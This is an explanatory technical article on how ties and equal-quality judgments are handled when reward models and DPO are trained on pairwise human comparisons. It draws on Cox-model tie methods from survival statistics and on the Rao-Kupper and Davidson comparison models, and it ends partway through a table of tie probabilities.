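# Ties and equal-quality judgments in training reward models on human comparisons

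## What a tie is in preference training, and why the standard model has no place for it

Preference training teaches a language model from comparisons. A person, or another model used in place of one, reads two responses to the same prompt and picks the better one. Training then makes the language model more likely to answer like the winner. Developers use comparisons because people often find it easier to say which of two answers is better than to write the best answer or score each one. Sometimes the two responses seem equally good, and a judgment that neither is better is called a tie. The Bradley-Terry model, the statistical model behind most preference training, doesn't allow for ties because it assumes that one of the two responses always wins.

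A preference dataset can list one response as the winner even when both received the same score. In UltraFeedback, a public dataset of responses scored by GPT-4, one prompt asks for the professional activity of Ninette de Valois. One response describes her as a dancer and choreographer who founded the Royal Ballet in London, and ends with "Confidence: 95%". The other gives the same facts without that line. GPT-4 gave both an 8.5, but UltraFeedback Binarized, a version that developers commonly train on, lists the response with the confidence line as the winner. *TODO* (Guo, Yin and colleagues, 2025) includes this example and reports that 12.1% of the pairs in UltraFeedback Binarized are ties.

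The way the dataset was built explains how one of two responses with equal scores can be labeled the winner. In *Zephyr*, Tunstall, Beeching and colleagues (2023) started from 64,000 prompts with four rated responses each. They took the response with the highest mean score as "chosen" and picked one of the other three at random as "rejected". When two responses share the top score, the random pick can be the other top-scoring response. (Elsewhere the paper describes the rejected response as lower-scoring, which does not fit the de Valois pair.) In the training data, the tied pair then looks just like a decisive pair, one in which a judge found one response better.

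### How comparisons become a reward

A reward model is a network that reads a prompt and a response and returns one number, the reward. Write r₁ and r₂ for the rewards of two responses and Δ for the difference r₁ − r₂. The Bradley-Terry model turns the difference into a probability:

P(first response wins) = exp(r₁) / (exp(r₁) + exp(r₂)) = σ(Δ), where σ(Δ) = 1 / (1 + exp(−Δ)).

A reward difference of 0 gives the first response a 50% chance of winning, a difference of 1 gives it 73%, and a difference of 2 gives it 88%. Training adjusts the network to minimize the average of −log σ(Δ) over all pairs, where Δ is the winner's reward minus the loser's. This log loss is 0.69 at Δ = 0, 0.31 at Δ = 1 and 0.13 at Δ = 2. It never reaches zero, so every recorded win raises the winner's reward relative to the loser's. The effect is strongest when the model has the order wrong, and it shrinks as the winner's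 lead grows. *From Approximation to Emergence* (Zhao, 2026) describes the procedure as logistic regression on reward differences.

The two win probabilities, σ(Δ) and σ(−Δ), add up to exactly one, which leaves no probability for a tie. If the rewards are equal, each response has a 50% chance of winning, but one of them still has to win. Unless the rewards are exactly equal, the model always gives the response with the higher reward the better chance, as Chen, Yang and colleagues (2024) point out in *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties*. Strictly speaking, a tie therefore has probability zero under the model, and its log-likelihood is minus infinity. If annotators have marked any ties, either the data or the model has to change before training can continue.

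Comparisons also don't determine the overall level of the reward. Adding 5 to the reward of every response to a prompt leaves each Δ, and therefore the loss, unchanged. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) trained simulated robots and Atari players on people's comparisons of short video clips. They called the position of the rewards "underdetermined" and normalized them to a mean of zero. Comparisons do provide evidence about the size of the differences. Doubling a Δ of 1 raises the predicted chance of winning from 73% to 88%, and the frequency of wins shows which is closer to the truth. With few comparisons, though, one response may win them all. The loss then keeps falling as Δ grows, and only regularization or the end of training stops that growth.

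In reinforcement learning from human feedback, the reward model then scores new responses while an algorithm adjusts the language model to earn higher scores. Without a constraint, the language model can drift toward odd responses that the reward model scores too highly. Developers therefore subtract a penalty equal to a constant β times the KL divergence, which measures how far the model's distribution over responses has moved from that of a fixed reference model, usually its own starting point. The best policy under this objective gives each response a probability proportional to π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x,y)/β), where π_ref is the reference model's probability for response y to prompt x. The odds of one response against another are therefore the reference odds times exp(Δ/β), where Δ is the difference between their rewards. Only the ratio Δ/β matters, so halving the true reward differences has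 the same effect as doubling β. With β = 0.1, even a small spurious difference of 0.2 between two equally good answers multiplies the odds by more than seven.

Direct preference optimization (DPO) skips the separate reward model. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) solves the closed form for the reward, which gives r(x,y) = β log(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)) + β log Z(x). Here π is the policy, the language model in training, and Z(x) is a normalizing sum that would take a great deal of computation. But Z depends only on the prompt, and the Bradley-Terry probability depends only on differences between responses to the same prompt, so Z cancels. This leaves a loss on the language model itself, −log σ(m), where the reward margin m is β log(π/π_ref) for the winner minus the same quantity for the loser. DPO keeps the reward model's log loss and therefore its assumption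 that a comparison has only two outcomes. Chen and colleagues note that the formula for the margin does not depend on Bradley-Terry, so a comparison model that allows ties can replace Bradley-Terry.

### What a pipeline can do with a tie

Developers can discard tied pairs, force annotators to choose, split each tie evenly between the two responses, or use a model that gives ties their own probability. Suppose 100 annotators compare responses A and B to one prompt, and 50 prefer A, 30 prefer B, and 20 call it a tie. The table gives the reward difference that best fits these judgments under each option.

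| Treatment | What training uses | Fitted Δ |
|---|---|---|
| Discard | 50 wins for A, 30 for B | 0.51 |
| Force a choice, all ties to A | 70 wins for A, 30 for B | 0.85 |
| Force a choice, all ties to B | 50 wins for A, 50 for B | 0.00 |
| Split | 60 wins for A, 40 for B | 0.41 |
| Own probability, Rao-Kupper model | all three counts | 0.42 |
| Own probability, Davidson model | all three counts | 0.51 |

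The simplest way to handle ties is to discard them. According to Chen and colleagues, Meta's Llama 3 developers trained with DPO on pairs labeled "significantly better" or "better" and left out pairs of similar responses.

When a choice is forced, the annotator or the pipeline picks a winner even if the responses seem equal. If annotators choose at random, the fitted model is, on average, close to the one from splitting ties evenly, with some extra noise. If they consistently use a cue such as length or which answer came first, that bias enters the reward as though it were quality.

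Splitting counts a tie as half a win for each side, which is the same as a target probability of 0.5. The loss on a tied pair, −½ log σ(Δ) − ½ log σ(−Δ), is lowest at Δ = 0, so training pulls the two rewards together. Christiano and colleagues split ties this way when judges marked two clips as equally good, but they excluded pairs from the training data when judges said they were unable to compare the clips.

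The models in the last two rows add a third outcome to Bradley-Terry. In the Rao-Kupper model (1967), a judge declares a tie when the perceived difference falls below a threshold. In the Davidson model (1970), the tie probability is proportional to the geometric mean of the two win probabilities. The two models give different results for the example because they make different assumptions about how ties arise, and both fit 100 judgments of one pair perfectly.

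### What the annotator may have meant

A tie button collects several different situations under one label, and a treatment that suits one of them can be wrong for another.

Two responses may tie because they really are equal, which happens easily when a question has one short right answer. In *Drawing Conclusions from Draws*, Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) studied votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare two anonymous chatbots. They had GPT-4.1 rate the difficulty and subjectivity of 3,000 queries from 0 to 5. Draws were 1.37 times as likely on the easiest queries and 1.35 times as likely on the most objective ones, while the closeness of the two chatbots' overall ratings made almost no difference. This is a problem for leaderboards, because it means a draw is weak evidence that two chatbots are equally able. But a reward model scores individual responses, and two correct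 answers to an easy question should get about the same reward, so the finding supports treating at least these ties as evidence that Δ is near zero.

A tie can also mean that the difference is too small for the annotator to notice or to bother with. Rao and Kupper had this case in mind. Zero is then the wrong target, because the true Δ is small but real. *A practical guide and software for analysing pairwise comparison experiments* (2017) simulated observers who answer "no preference" whenever the difference falls below a threshold. Counting each such answer as half a vote for each item gave narrower confidence intervals but made the estimated distances between items too small. People's thresholds also differ. In *Transitivity, Time Consumption, and Quality of Preference Judgments in Crowdsourcing* (2021), agreement between judges fell to a kappa of 0.073, where zero is chance level, when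 the only distinction left was tie versus no tie. Merging ties with wins for one side gave 0.247 or 0.266, depending on the side. Whether a pair counts as a tie may depend as much on who is judging as on the responses.

Two answers can also tie because both are bad. *Chatbot Arena Meets Nuggets* (2025) counts such cases among the ties in its Arena data. Bradley-Terry can't distinguish them from ties between excellent answers, since both imply Δ = 0 and comparisons don't determine the overall level of the reward. A split label correctly trains the model to give two bad answers equal rewards, but it doesn't train the model to make those rewards low.

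Finally, each response may be better in its own way. If one is thorough and the other brief, an annotator who values both may call it a tie. Guo and colleagues reproduce an Arena vote that may be an example. One chatbot answered a question about the height of Mount Everest with a paragraph, the other with a sentence, and the user saw no obvious difference. This could equally be a case of plain equality. Across several annotators, offsetting strengths tend to show up as disagreement. In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) examined two datasets with several judgments per pair and found diverging preferences in 39% of pairs in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2. Verbosity played a part in 38% and 44% of the disagreements they analyzed, and errors in 14% and 24%. A pair that splits annotators evenly and a pair that everyone calls a tie both pull a Bradley-Terry model toward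 Δ = 0. The difference matters to someone deciding how the model should behave, because many users will dislike whichever answer they get on the divided pair.

### The comparison with survival statistics, and what is at stake

Survival statistics, which studies the time until an event such as death, ran into a similar problem decades ago. Its main model, the Cox model, is fitted to data on which subject has the event first among those still at risk, much as Bradley-Terry is fitted to data on which response wins. It also assumes that one subject always comes first. When medical records give only the day or month of death, two deaths can share a date, which breaks this assumption. Statisticians developed several methods for handling such ties, and the errors of these methods are well understood. The parallel is imperfect because two deaths on the same day nearly always happened in an order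 that the record missed, while two answers may be equally good.

For preference training, the treatment of ties can affect the reward scale, the information that annotators' work yields, and the behavior of DPO.

Reward scale is the size of the fitted reward differences relative to the true ones. In the table above, it changes a lot with the treatment of ties, even though the judgments are identical, and real votes show a similar pattern. *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* (2026) computed preference margins between pairs of Arena chatbots in three ways. The margin at the 10th percentile was 0.133 with ties dropped, 0.105 with ties counted as half-votes, and 0.093 with every tie counted against the first model. Detecting these margins would take 186, 300 and 385 judgments, respectively. Because the margins are between chatbots, they show how sensitive the arithmetic is to the treatment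 of ties, but not which figure is right.

A reward model can also favor one response when annotators saw no difference. Zhang and colleagues trained a Bradley-Terry model on majority labels from MultiPref and measured the win probability it gave to the response it scored higher. This probability averaged 0.79 on pairs where annotators agreed on a winner and 0.66 on pairs that most annotators called ties. Random error alone would raise the average somewhat, since the measure cannot fall below 0.5, but 0.66 is a sizeable preference for a pair that most annotators found even. *Reward Lightning* (2026) describes the same tendency in reward models for video.

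A discarded tie costs as much to collect as a decisive judgment but contributes no information. Rao and Kupper objected in 1967, in a passage that Chen and colleagues quote, that a model with no room for ties wastes some of the information judges give when they express no preference. In experiments with a simulated judge, Christiano and colleagues observed that ties gave their reward model a good deal of information as long as ties were not too common. How much information a tie provides depends on which of the meanings above it has.

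Labeling one of two equal answers the winner affects the language model more directly in DPO, because there is no separate reward model to inspect or rescale first. With such a label, as in the de Valois pair, the loss falls whenever the language model shifts probability toward the listed winner, including its confidence line, relative to the other answer.

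## Theory: how survival statistics handles tied event times

Statisticians have argued over how to handle tied deaths in the Cox model since David Cox published it in 1972. Some of their formulas, when applied to a pair of responses, are the same as discarding the tie, and others are nearly the same as splitting it.

### The Cox model and its partial likelihood

The Cox model describes a subject's hazard, the rate at which an event such as death happens to people who have not yet had it. A hazard of 0.01 per day means that someone alive this morning has about a 1% chance of dying today. Cox (1972), in *Regression Models and Life-Tables*, gave a subject with characteristics z the hazard

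λ(t; z) = λ₀(t) · exp(zβ).

The baseline hazard λ₀(t) is the same for everyone and may vary over time in any way. The factor exp(zβ) is the subject's risk weight, w, and β contains the effects researchers want to estimate, such as the effect of a drug. At every moment, a subject with weight 3 has three times the hazard of a subject with weight 1.

Cox wanted to estimate β without assuming anything about the baseline. The solution was to look only at the moments when an event happens and ask whom it happened to. Suppose doctors are following three patients with weights 3, 2 and 1, and one of them dies. At that moment their hazards are 3λ₀, 2λ₀ and λ₀. The baseline cancels, and the probability that the death was the first patient's is 3/(3 + 2 + 1), or one half. In general,

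P(the event happens to subject i) = wᵢ / (sum of w over the risk set),

where the risk set contains everyone still under observation who has not yet had the event. Patients who leave the study early count in the risk sets up to their departure and drop out of later ones. Periods without events contribute nothing, because, as McCullagh and Nelder explain in their textbook, the hazard could in principle have been zero throughout them.

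The partial likelihood is the product of these fractions over all events, and the fitted β is the value that makes it largest. If the three patients die in the order 3, 2, 1, the product is 3/6 × 2/3 × 1/1 = 1/3. Only the order matters, so measuring time on a stretched or compressed scale changes nothing. (Cox at first called the product a conditional likelihood. When several discussants asked what exactly it was conditional on, Cox admitted that the paper was "unduly cryptic" on this point, and the present name dates from a second paper in 1975.)

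### Why recorded times coincide

The Cox model treats time as continuous, so the probability that two independent events happen at exactly the same instant is zero, just as the probability of a tie is zero in Bradley-Terry. Ties still appear in real data because event times are recorded in coarse units. Cox's own example used 42 leukemia patients, half on a drug and half in a control group, whose remissions doctors had timed in weeks. Of the 30 relapses, 23 fell in the same week as at least one other, and four fell in week 8.

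Ties become much larger when researchers can detect an event only at a clinic visit. Huang, Varadhan and Carlson (2019), in *Modeling of Clinical Phenotypes Assessed at Discrete Study Visits*, analyzed the onset of frailty in 3,605 older adults. Doctors checked them three and seven years after the study began, and found that 307 had become frail by the first check and another 187 by the second. All 307 have the same recorded time, although they must have become frail at different moments during the three years.

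### What number to give a tied set

Suppose the earlier patients with weights 3 and 2 die on the same day, while the patient with weight 1 survives. The partial likelihood needs a factor for this day.

John Kalbfleisch and Ross Prentice assumed in 1973 that tied deaths happened in some order that was not recorded. Either the patient with weight 3 died first, which has probability 3/6 × 2/3 = 1/3, or the patient with weight 2 did, which has probability 2/6 × 3/4 = 1/4. Only one of these orders can have happened, so the probability of the tied set is their sum, 7/12 or 0.583. Statisticians call this the exact method. Many divide the sum by the number of orders to get an average, which doesn't change the estimates. Breheny's lecture notes, *Tied survival times; estimation of survival probabilities*, introduce the average as treating all ways of breaking the tie as equally likely. That describes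 how the average is taken, but the orders can still have different probabilities under the model, as 1/3 and 1/4 do here.

The number of orders grows very fast. Ten tied subjects have 3,628,800, and 307 have far too many to list. SAS's *The PHREG Procedure*, the manual for a commercial program that fits Cox models, gives an equivalent integral instead:

∫₀^∞ ∏ (1 − exp(−aᵢt)) · exp(−t) dt,

where the product runs over the tied subjects and aᵢ is subject i's weight divided by the total weight of the survivors. The integral describes a race. The variable t stands for the moment when the first of the survivors would have the event, on a clock that makes their combined rate equal to one, and each factor is the probability that a tied subject gets there earlier. In the example, a is 3 and 2, and the integral equals 1 − 1/4 − 1/3 + 1/6, which is again 7/12. Huang and colleagues approximated the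 integral with a bell curve around its peak and fitted the frailty data in 1.4 seconds.

Before such shortcuts existed, the usual answer was to simplify the fractions. The Breslow method keeps every tied subject in every denominator, as if nobody had left the risk set yet:

(product of the tied weights) / (sum of w over the risk set)ᵈ,

where d is the number of tied subjects. Here that gives 3/6 × 2/6 = 1/6. This is the value for one order, so comparing it with the exact method means multiplying by 2!, the number of orders, which gives 0.333. As Breheny points out, the denominator is always too large, because whoever died first was no longer at risk when the other patient died. Another way to see the error is that the formula draws patients with replacement. In the example, 39% of its probability goes to impossible outcomes in which the same patient dies twice.

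The estimates depend on how the likelihood changes with β, so the low value of 0.333 does not by itself measure the damage. Kalbfleisch and Prentice had already proposed the Breslow formula in the published discussion of Cox's paper, where Richard Peto also proposed a "rough" probability that comes to 0.5 in this example. Peto's version differs from Breslow's only by a constant that doesn't depend on β, so both give the same estimates.

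Bradley Efron suggested a compromise in 1977. One of the tied patients has left the risk set by the time of the next death, but nobody knows which, so Efron's method subtracts their average weight. The average of 3 and 2 is 2.5, which gives 3/6 × 2/(6 − 2.5) = 0.286, or 0.571 after multiplying by 2!. With W for the total weight of the risk set and w̄ for the average weight of the tied subjects, the general formula is

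(product of the tied weights) / [W · (W − w̄) · (W − 2w̄) ⋯ (W − (d−1)w̄)].

The calculation is almost as easy as Breslow's and much closer to the exact value.

Cox's own proposal in 1972 rested on a different assumption. It treats time as moving in steps, so that two deaths in one step really are simultaneous and have no hidden order. In each step, the risk weight multiplies a subject's odds of having the event:

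λ / (1 − λ) = exp(zβ) · λ₀ / (1 − λ₀).

The discrete method takes as given that d subjects had the event, and compares the set that did with every other set of the same size. The sets of two in the example have weight products 3 × 2 = 6, 3 × 1 = 3 and 2 × 1 = 2, so the observed set has probability 6/11, or 0.545. This is the same calculation as conditional logistic regression. It becomes laborious when there are many possible sets. In week 6 of the leukemia study, three of the 33 patients at risk relapsed, which makes 5,456 possible sets. Cox could reduce them to four terms only because the patients differed only in their treatment group.

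Peto objected to this treatment for clinical trials. He argued that if time is continuous and the records round it, the discrete formula isn't the correct likelihood, and that if an approximation will do, an easier one is available. Cox largely agreed, replying that the logistic form is sensible for a process that really happens in steps but only a first approximation for rounded data, where weekly and monthly records of the same patients would give slightly different values of β.

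Ross Prentice and Lynn Gloeckler avoided this inconsistency in 1978 by modeling the rounding itself. Suppose a subject with weight 1 has probability α of getting through a given interval without the event. Under the Cox model, a subject with weight w then has probability αʷ of getting through it without the event and probability 1 − αʷ of having the event during it. The likelihood multiplies these probabilities over all subjects and intervals, and β keeps its original meaning as an effect on the hazard. Ties need no special rule, because a tie is just two subjects having the event in the same interval. The method adds one parameter α for each interval, and Huang and colleagues warn against using it when visits are so frequent that the number of parameters comes close to the number of events.

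In a grouped-time model, the answer to the example depends on the length of the interval. Given that exactly two of the three patients died, the probability that they were the patients with weights 3 and 2 is close to 0.545 for a very short interval, the same as in the discrete method. It rises to 0.586 if α is 0.8. In *An Accurate Computational Approach for Partial Likelihood Using Poisson-Binomial Distributions*, Cho, Hong and Du (2025) base their method on this conditional probability and show that the exact, Breslow, Efron and discrete methods all approximate it.

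Researchers can also break ties by adding jitter, a small random amount, to each recorded time. In a 2011 exchange on the R mailing list, Terry Therneau, who wrote R's survival package, called this the worst approximation and warned that it can give "seriously strange results". Broström (2011) replied in *Cox model approximaions* that breaking ties at random might not be a bad idea, because a random order gives an estimate of the exact likelihood, possibly an unbiased one, and averaging over several random orders would improve it. In the example, jitter produces 1/3 or 1/4 with equal chance. The mean is 7/24, half the exact 7/12, so Broström's guess is right for the likelihood up to a constant factor. But programs maximize the logarithm of the likelihood, and the mean of the logarithms is lower than the logarithm of the mean. The gap is tiny here but matters much more for a pair.

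Hanley (2007), in *how coxph in R handles ties*, worked through a five-subject example that shows how the choice affects an estimate. Two subjects have a certain trait and three don't, and one from each group dies at the same recorded time. The table gives the estimated effect of the trait, the values from the three-patient example, and the name of each method in the software of the time.

| Method | Tied set with weights 3 and 2 | Hazard ratio in Hanley's example | Name in R | Name in SAS | Name in Stata |
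|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact | 0.583 | 1.64 | not available | exact | exactm |
| Efron | 0.571 | 1.58 | efron | efron | efron |
| Discrete | 0.545 | 1.73 (an odds ratio) | exact | discrete | exactp |
| Breslow | 0.333 | 1.50 | breslow | breslow | breslow |

Breslow's estimate is the closest to 1, which would mean no effect, and it tends to be too small in simulations with a known true effect. The name "exact" can mislead anyone who borrows these methods, because it meant the discrete method in R and the average over orders in SAS. Without ties, all four methods give identical results.

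### A comparison is a risk set of two

F. Downton of the University of Birmingham connected the Cox model to comparisons in the discussion of the paper that introduced it. Downton considered pairs of specimens, one given treatment A and the other treatment B, and noted which one fails first. Each pair is a risk set of two, and the probability that B's specimen fails first is exp(β)/(1 + exp(β)). Downton then extended the argument to sets of treatments "ranked in order of preference", and remarked that ties could be added in principle, "although the algebra may not come out so neatly".

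For two responses it comes out very neatly. Let each response be a subject, let winning the comparison be having the event first, and let the risk weight be the exponential of the reward, so that w₁ = exp(r₁) and w₂ = exp(r₂). The probability that the first response wins is w₁/(w₁ + w₂) = σ(Δ), which is the Bradley-Terry model. The loser is then alone in the risk set and comes last with probability one, so it adds nothing. If the annotator calls a tie, the formulas above give:

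- Exact: w₁/(w₁ + w₂) × 1 + w₂/(w₁ + w₂) × 1 = 1
- Discrete: w₁w₂ / w₁w₂ = 1
- Breslow: w₁w₂ / (w₁ + w₂)² = σ(Δ)σ(−Δ)
- Efron: w₁w₂ / [(w₁ + w₂) · (w₁ + w₂)/2] = 2σ(Δ)σ(−Δ)

A likelihood of 1 has a logarithm of zero whatever the rewards are, so the tie has no effect on training. The exact method gives 1 because it assumes that one response was really better and adds up the probabilities of the two possibilities, one of which must be true. The discrete method and the method of Cho and colleagues give 1 because only one set of two can be drawn from a risk set of two. In the grouped-time model, the probability of a tie is (1 − α^w₁)(1 − α^w₂). If every pair has its own α, the fit can push α to zero, where this probability is 1 for any rewards and the tie again provides no information.

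With the Breslow and Efron methods, the loss on a tie is −log σ(Δ) − log σ(−Δ), apart from a constant. This is the loss from two decisive comparisons, one won by each response, and it is lowest at Δ = 0. It is twice the loss from splitting, which counts a tie as half a win for each response. In the earlier example of 100 annotators, the exact and discrete methods give Δ = 0.51, the same as discarding ties. Breslow and Efron count each of the 20 ties as a full win for both responses, so they fit Δ to 70 wins against 50 and give 0.34, compared with 0.41 from splitting.

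Efron's method is normally a very good approximation to the exact one, but it fails for a tied pair. Efron's formula gives a tie the value 0.21 if the true difference is Δ = 2 and 0.5 if Δ = 0, while the exact value is 1 in both cases. The approximation fails because it relies on the tied subjects being a small part of the risk set. *Logit Models for Sets of Ranked Items* (Allison and Christakis, 1994) repeats an earlier finding that Breslow's method becomes inaccurate when the tied items are a substantial fraction of those still to be ranked. In a tied pair, that fraction is 100%. Someone who believes that each tie hides a real order therefore has no reason to use Breslow or Efron on pairs, because these methods favor equal rewards only as a result of the approximation.

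Breaking a tie at random amounts to discarding it if we average the likelihood, and to splitting it if we average the log-likelihood. The pair has a likelihood of σ(Δ) half the time and σ(−Δ) the other half. These add up to one, so the average likelihood is ½ whatever Δ is, and the tie has no effect. But a reward model is trained on the average of the logarithms, ½ log σ(Δ) + ½ log σ(−Δ), which is the splitting loss with its sign reversed. Breaking ties by coin flip during training therefore works like splitting, not like the exact method that Broström wanted to approximate.

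### Ties inside longer rankings

A tie can be informative even under the exact method if the annotator also ranked other responses. Statisticians model a full ranking as a series of choices: the judge picks the best item, then the best of the rest, and so on. *Survey Statistics* (2026) writes the probability that a voter ranks three candidates Other, Left, Right as the chance of choosing Other from all three, times the chance of choosing Left over Right. This model is called the exploded logit, or Plackett-Luce model. It follows from assuming that each item's utility is a fixed part plus random noise from a particular skewed distribution, and that the judge ranks items by utility.

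Allison and Christakis noticed that the formula is identical to the Cox partial likelihood, with a better rank in place of an earlier event. Researchers could therefore analyze rankings with existing survival software by treating each respondent as a separate group of subjects. They could also borrow its methods for ties. Suppose that a respondent gives six items the ranks 1, 2, 3, 3, 4 and 5. If the tied items have weights a and b, and the two items below them have weights c and d, the exact method gives the tied pair the factor

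a/(a+b+c+d) × b/(b+c+d) + b/(a+b+c+d) × a/(a+c+d).

This is the same sum over lost orders as in the patient example, and it depends on the weights because c and d are still in the risk set. If a respondent ties all the items, the likelihood is 1, and Allison and Christakis conclude that the respondent "contributes no information about the parameters". The same is true when a respondent compares only two responses and ties them.

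The three-patient example can stand for a ranking in which an annotator judges responses A and B equal and both better than C. The probability of 7/12 is then the chance that A and B both beat C. It depends mostly on their lead over C, but also on the gap between A and B. If the weight of C stays at 1 and the average reward of A and B is fixed, so that the product of their weights stays at 6, the probability is 0.590 when A and B have equal weights, 0.583 when their weights are 3 and 2, and 0.482 when they are 6 and 1. The probability is highest when A and B are equal because the weaker of the two also has to beat C.

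Splitting this ranking into pairs loses some of that structure. If a pipeline keeps "A beats C" and "B beats C" and discards the tie, multiplying the probabilities of the two wins gives 3/4 × 2/3 = 0.5, whereas the ranking model gives 0.583. Multiplying treats the wins as independent, but in the ranking model both depend on the same random draw for C, and a bad draw for C makes both more likely.

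A tie's effect on the likelihood also depends on its position in the ranking. Albagli (2026), in *Estimating Preferences from Coarse Rankings*, proves that a tied group at the bottom always contributes a factor of 1. If A comes first and B and C tie below it, the likelihood is the chance of choosing A from the three. Albagli applies this result to surveys that ask people to name their top few items from a list without ordering them. For such data, the paper shows that the tie method of Allison and Christakis gives the same likelihood as a more complicated model economists had developed.

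Software for rankings now offers the same options for handling ties as software for survival times. Stata's *cmrologit* command fits the exploded logit and lets users choose the exact (default), Breslow or Efron method. The manual illustrates ties with a study that asked managers to pick and rank the best six of 20 fictitious job applicants. One manager instead sorted the six into three top candidates and three acceptable ones. The exact method can use this answer because each top candidate ranked above all the acceptable ones, and each acceptable candidate ranked above all those left out. Comparing only the top three with one another would have given no information.

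### A lost order or a real opinion

The exact method's value of 1 for a tied pair depends on the tie hiding an order. That is safe to believe about deaths, but for preferences it is only an assumption, which the literature on rankings states openly. Allison and Christakis "presume that the respondent really has a preference ordering" for the tied items. Albagli assumes that ties come from the survey's design, not from indifference. Stata's calculation treats a person who reports a tie as holding one strict order, with all orders that fit the answer equally likely.

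Some preference data fit this description. Equal scores on a numerical scale, such as the two 8.5s in the de Valois pair, resemble dates rounded to the week, because a finer scale might have separated them. But an annotator who presses a tie button after reading two correct one-line answers may have no order to report, and asking for more precision would only produce a random choice.

Allison and Christakis mention the discrete method as the alternative for respondents who really have no order among the tied items, but they decided against it because it doesn't follow from their utility model. It would not have helped with pairs anyway, since its likelihood for a tied pair is also 1. Like the exact method, it takes the tie as given and models only which items are in it. Neither method models how likely the annotator was to call a tie, which is the part that carries evidence about a pair.

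Kalbfleisch and Prentice argued in 1972 that a tie can be evidence that β is near zero. In their example, a study has just two subjects, who die at the same recorded time. Cox's discrete likelihood is then the same for every value of β, while the formula now named after Breslow peaks at β = 0. They preferred the peak because, if the subjects' characteristics differ widely and β is large, one should die well before the other. They added the condition that the time intervals must not be "unduly large". If doctors check only once every ten years, almost everyone ties, so a tie is weak evidence about β.

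A short calculation supports their intuition. Suppose the baseline hazard is constant and equal to 1, and the record rounds times to short intervals of length h. The probability that two subjects have the event in the same interval is then about h · w₁w₂/(w₁ + w₂). If the average of r₁ and r₂ stays fixed, this is proportional to √(σ(Δ)σ(−Δ)), which is highest at Δ = 0. Its logarithm is ½ log σ(Δ) + ½ log σ(−Δ), so maximizing it is the same as minimizing the splitting loss. The lost-order view therefore doesn't always lead to discarding ties. Even when every tie hides a real order, a tie is evidence that the two subjects were close, and with fine enough rounding this evidence has the same form as half a win for each.

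Preference data have no time scale, so nothing in them corresponds directly to h. The nearest equivalent is the smallest difference an annotator can see or cares to report. Stata's manual says it may be more appropriate psychologically to assume that tied items differ by less than some threshold, but that such a model requires more computation. For pairs, the extra computation is small. The Rao-Kupper model already contains such a threshold, and the geometric mean in the Davidson model has the same form as the square root above.

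## Theory: comparison models that give ties their own probability

Unlike the exact and discrete methods, a comparison model with three outcomes predicts how often annotators will call a tie, so each tie becomes evidence about Δ in the same way as a win. The Rao-Kupper and Davidson models each add one parameter to Bradley-Terry, but they make different assumptions about what a judge does. Both assumptions have a precedent in the work of the psychologist R. Duncan Luce. According to Horan's *Threshold Luce Rules*, Luce proposed two theories of how people choose between similar things. The first, from 1956, led to research on the smallest difference a person can notice. The second, from 1959, became a foundation of the study of choice.

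### The Rao-Kupper model: a threshold of perception

The Bradley-Terry model can describe a judge with imperfect perception. Suppose the judge perceives the difference Δ as Δ + ε, where ε is random noise from the logistic distribution, a bell-shaped curve centered on zero. The judge picks the first response when the perceived difference is above zero, meaning ε is greater than −Δ, which has probability σ(Δ). Bradley (1982), in *Paired Comparisons*, writes this probability as the area under the logistic curve to the right of −Δ. An older model by L. L. Thurstone uses a normal curve instead, and Bradley reports that the two give very similar results in practice.

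Rao and Kupper changed one step. They argued that a judge whose "sense of perception is not sharp enough" can't express a preference when the perceived difference is small. In their model, the judge names a winner only if the perceived difference is larger than a threshold α, and otherwise declares a tie. (This α has nothing to do with the interval probability α of the grouped-time model.) The three probabilities follow directly:

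- First response wins: Δ + ε > α, with probability σ(Δ − α)
- Second response wins: Δ + ε < −α, with probability σ(−Δ − α)
- Tie: the remainder, which simplifies to (θ² − 1) · σ(Δ − α) · σ(−Δ − α), where θ = exp(α)

If w₁ and w₂ are the exponentials of the rewards, the first line becomes w₁/(w₁ + θw₂), the form used in Hunter's *MM Algorithms for Generalized Bradley–Terry Models* (2004). When the threshold is zero, θ is 1 and the model reduces to Bradley-Terry. When the two responses have equal rewards, the probability of a tie is (θ − 1)/(θ + 1).

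The formula for a tie contains both win probabilities, so apart from the constant θ² − 1, a tie contributes the same factors to the likelihood as two decisive judgments, one won by each response. Caron and Doucet (2010) use this to fit the model in *Efficient Bayesian Inference for Generalized Bradley-Terry Models*, adding the number of ties to each side's number of wins.

### The Davidson model: Luce's choice axiom

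Under Luce's choice axiom, the odds of choosing one option over another don't depend on the other options available. If people choose soup over salad two to one, they should still do so after the restaurant adds a sandwich to the menu. Similarly, adding a tie button may take judgments away from both responses, but the odds between them should stay at w₁/w₂ = exp(Δ). Chen and colleagues note that the Rao-Kupper model violates this axiom.

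Davidson kept the rule and looked for a tie probability to go with it. The odds give one equation, and the three probabilities must add up to one, which gives a second. A third is still missing. Davidson made the tie probability proportional to the geometric mean of the two win probabilities, the square root of their product. The three outcomes then have probabilities in the ratio

w₁ : w₂ : 2ν√(w₁w₂), or equivalently exp(Δ/2) : exp(−Δ/2) : 2ν.

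Writing D for the sum exp(Δ/2) + exp(−Δ/2) + 2ν, the first response wins with probability exp(Δ/2)/D and the pair ties with probability 2ν/D.

The logarithm of the geometric mean √(w₁w₂) is the average of the rewards r₁ and r₂, so a tie behaves like a third option whose reward is that average plus a constant. Hunter explains that Davidson chose the geometric mean because the logarithms of the weights put the items on a linear scale. Firth, Kosmidis and Turner (2019), in *Davidson-Luce model for multi-item choice with ties*, add that the geometric mean has the same units as the weights, so the tie parameter has no units.

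When two responses are equal, ν is the odds of a tie against a decisive judgment, so the tie probability is ν/(1 + ν). The factor of 2 in the formula follows Chen and colleagues. Hunter leaves it out, as do Firth and colleagues, so a tie parameter of 2 in their notation is ν = 1 here.

### The two models side by side

Chen and colleagues chose the tie parameters rather than estimating them from data. They assumed that equal responses tie half the time, which means θ = 3 and ν = 1. The table gives the resulting probabilities for four reward differences.

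| Δ | Rao-Kupper: first wins | second wins | tie | Davidson: first wins | second wins | tie |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.250 | 0.250 | 0.500 | 0.250 | 0.250 | 0.500 |
| 1 | 0.475 | 0.109 | 0.415 | 0.387 | 0.143 | 0.470 |
| 2 | 0.711 | 0.043 | 0.246 | 0.534 | 0.072 | 0.393 |
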